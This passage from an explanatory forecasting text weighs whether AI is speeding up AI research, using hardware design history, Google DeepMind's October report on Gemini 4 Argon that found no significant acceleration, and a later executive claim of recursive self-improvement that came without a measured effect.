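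The feedback through hardware is slower. Better AI earns more money, which pays for more chips, but this raises the budget rather than the computation each dollar buys. AI could also help engineers design better chips, but computers have done that for decades. Moravec described how workstations had replaced drawing boards in the 1980s and helped cut the time to bring a new computer to market from two years to less than nine months. Past rates of hardware progress already include this help, so a forecaster should shorten D only if AI adds more than earlier design tools did.

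Google DeepMind's October report on its model Gemini 4 Argon included direct measurements and found no significant acceleration of AI research overall, according to iXBT's *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) ("Google announces self-improving AI. The company's own report finds no speed-up"). AI wrote more than 75% of the company's production code, but about 88% of changes still needed human work. People remained essential for choosing research directions, designing experiments and diagnosing training failures.

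The company's internal index, based on 92 tests, had risen by 0.118 points a month since April 2026, compared with 0.091 a month before that. The difference was not statistically significant. If it is real, and the index rises in step with the number of doublings, D has become about 23% shorter. A thousandfold gap that would have taken ten years to close would then take 7.7 years. Argon scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more investment and computing power rather than to help from AI.

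Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026) reports that in late November, by contrast, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credited the company's faster releases and better models to advances in recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to develop its successors. The two accounts may both be true, since Google had released further models after the October report and an important contribution can still be too small to show up in a noisy index. But unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026) ("AI self-improvement drives a leap in Gemini's abilities; Google DeepMind head says human oversight must remain") points out that Kavukcuoglu gave no figure for the effect. Without one, a forecaster cannot yet use his statement to adjust D.
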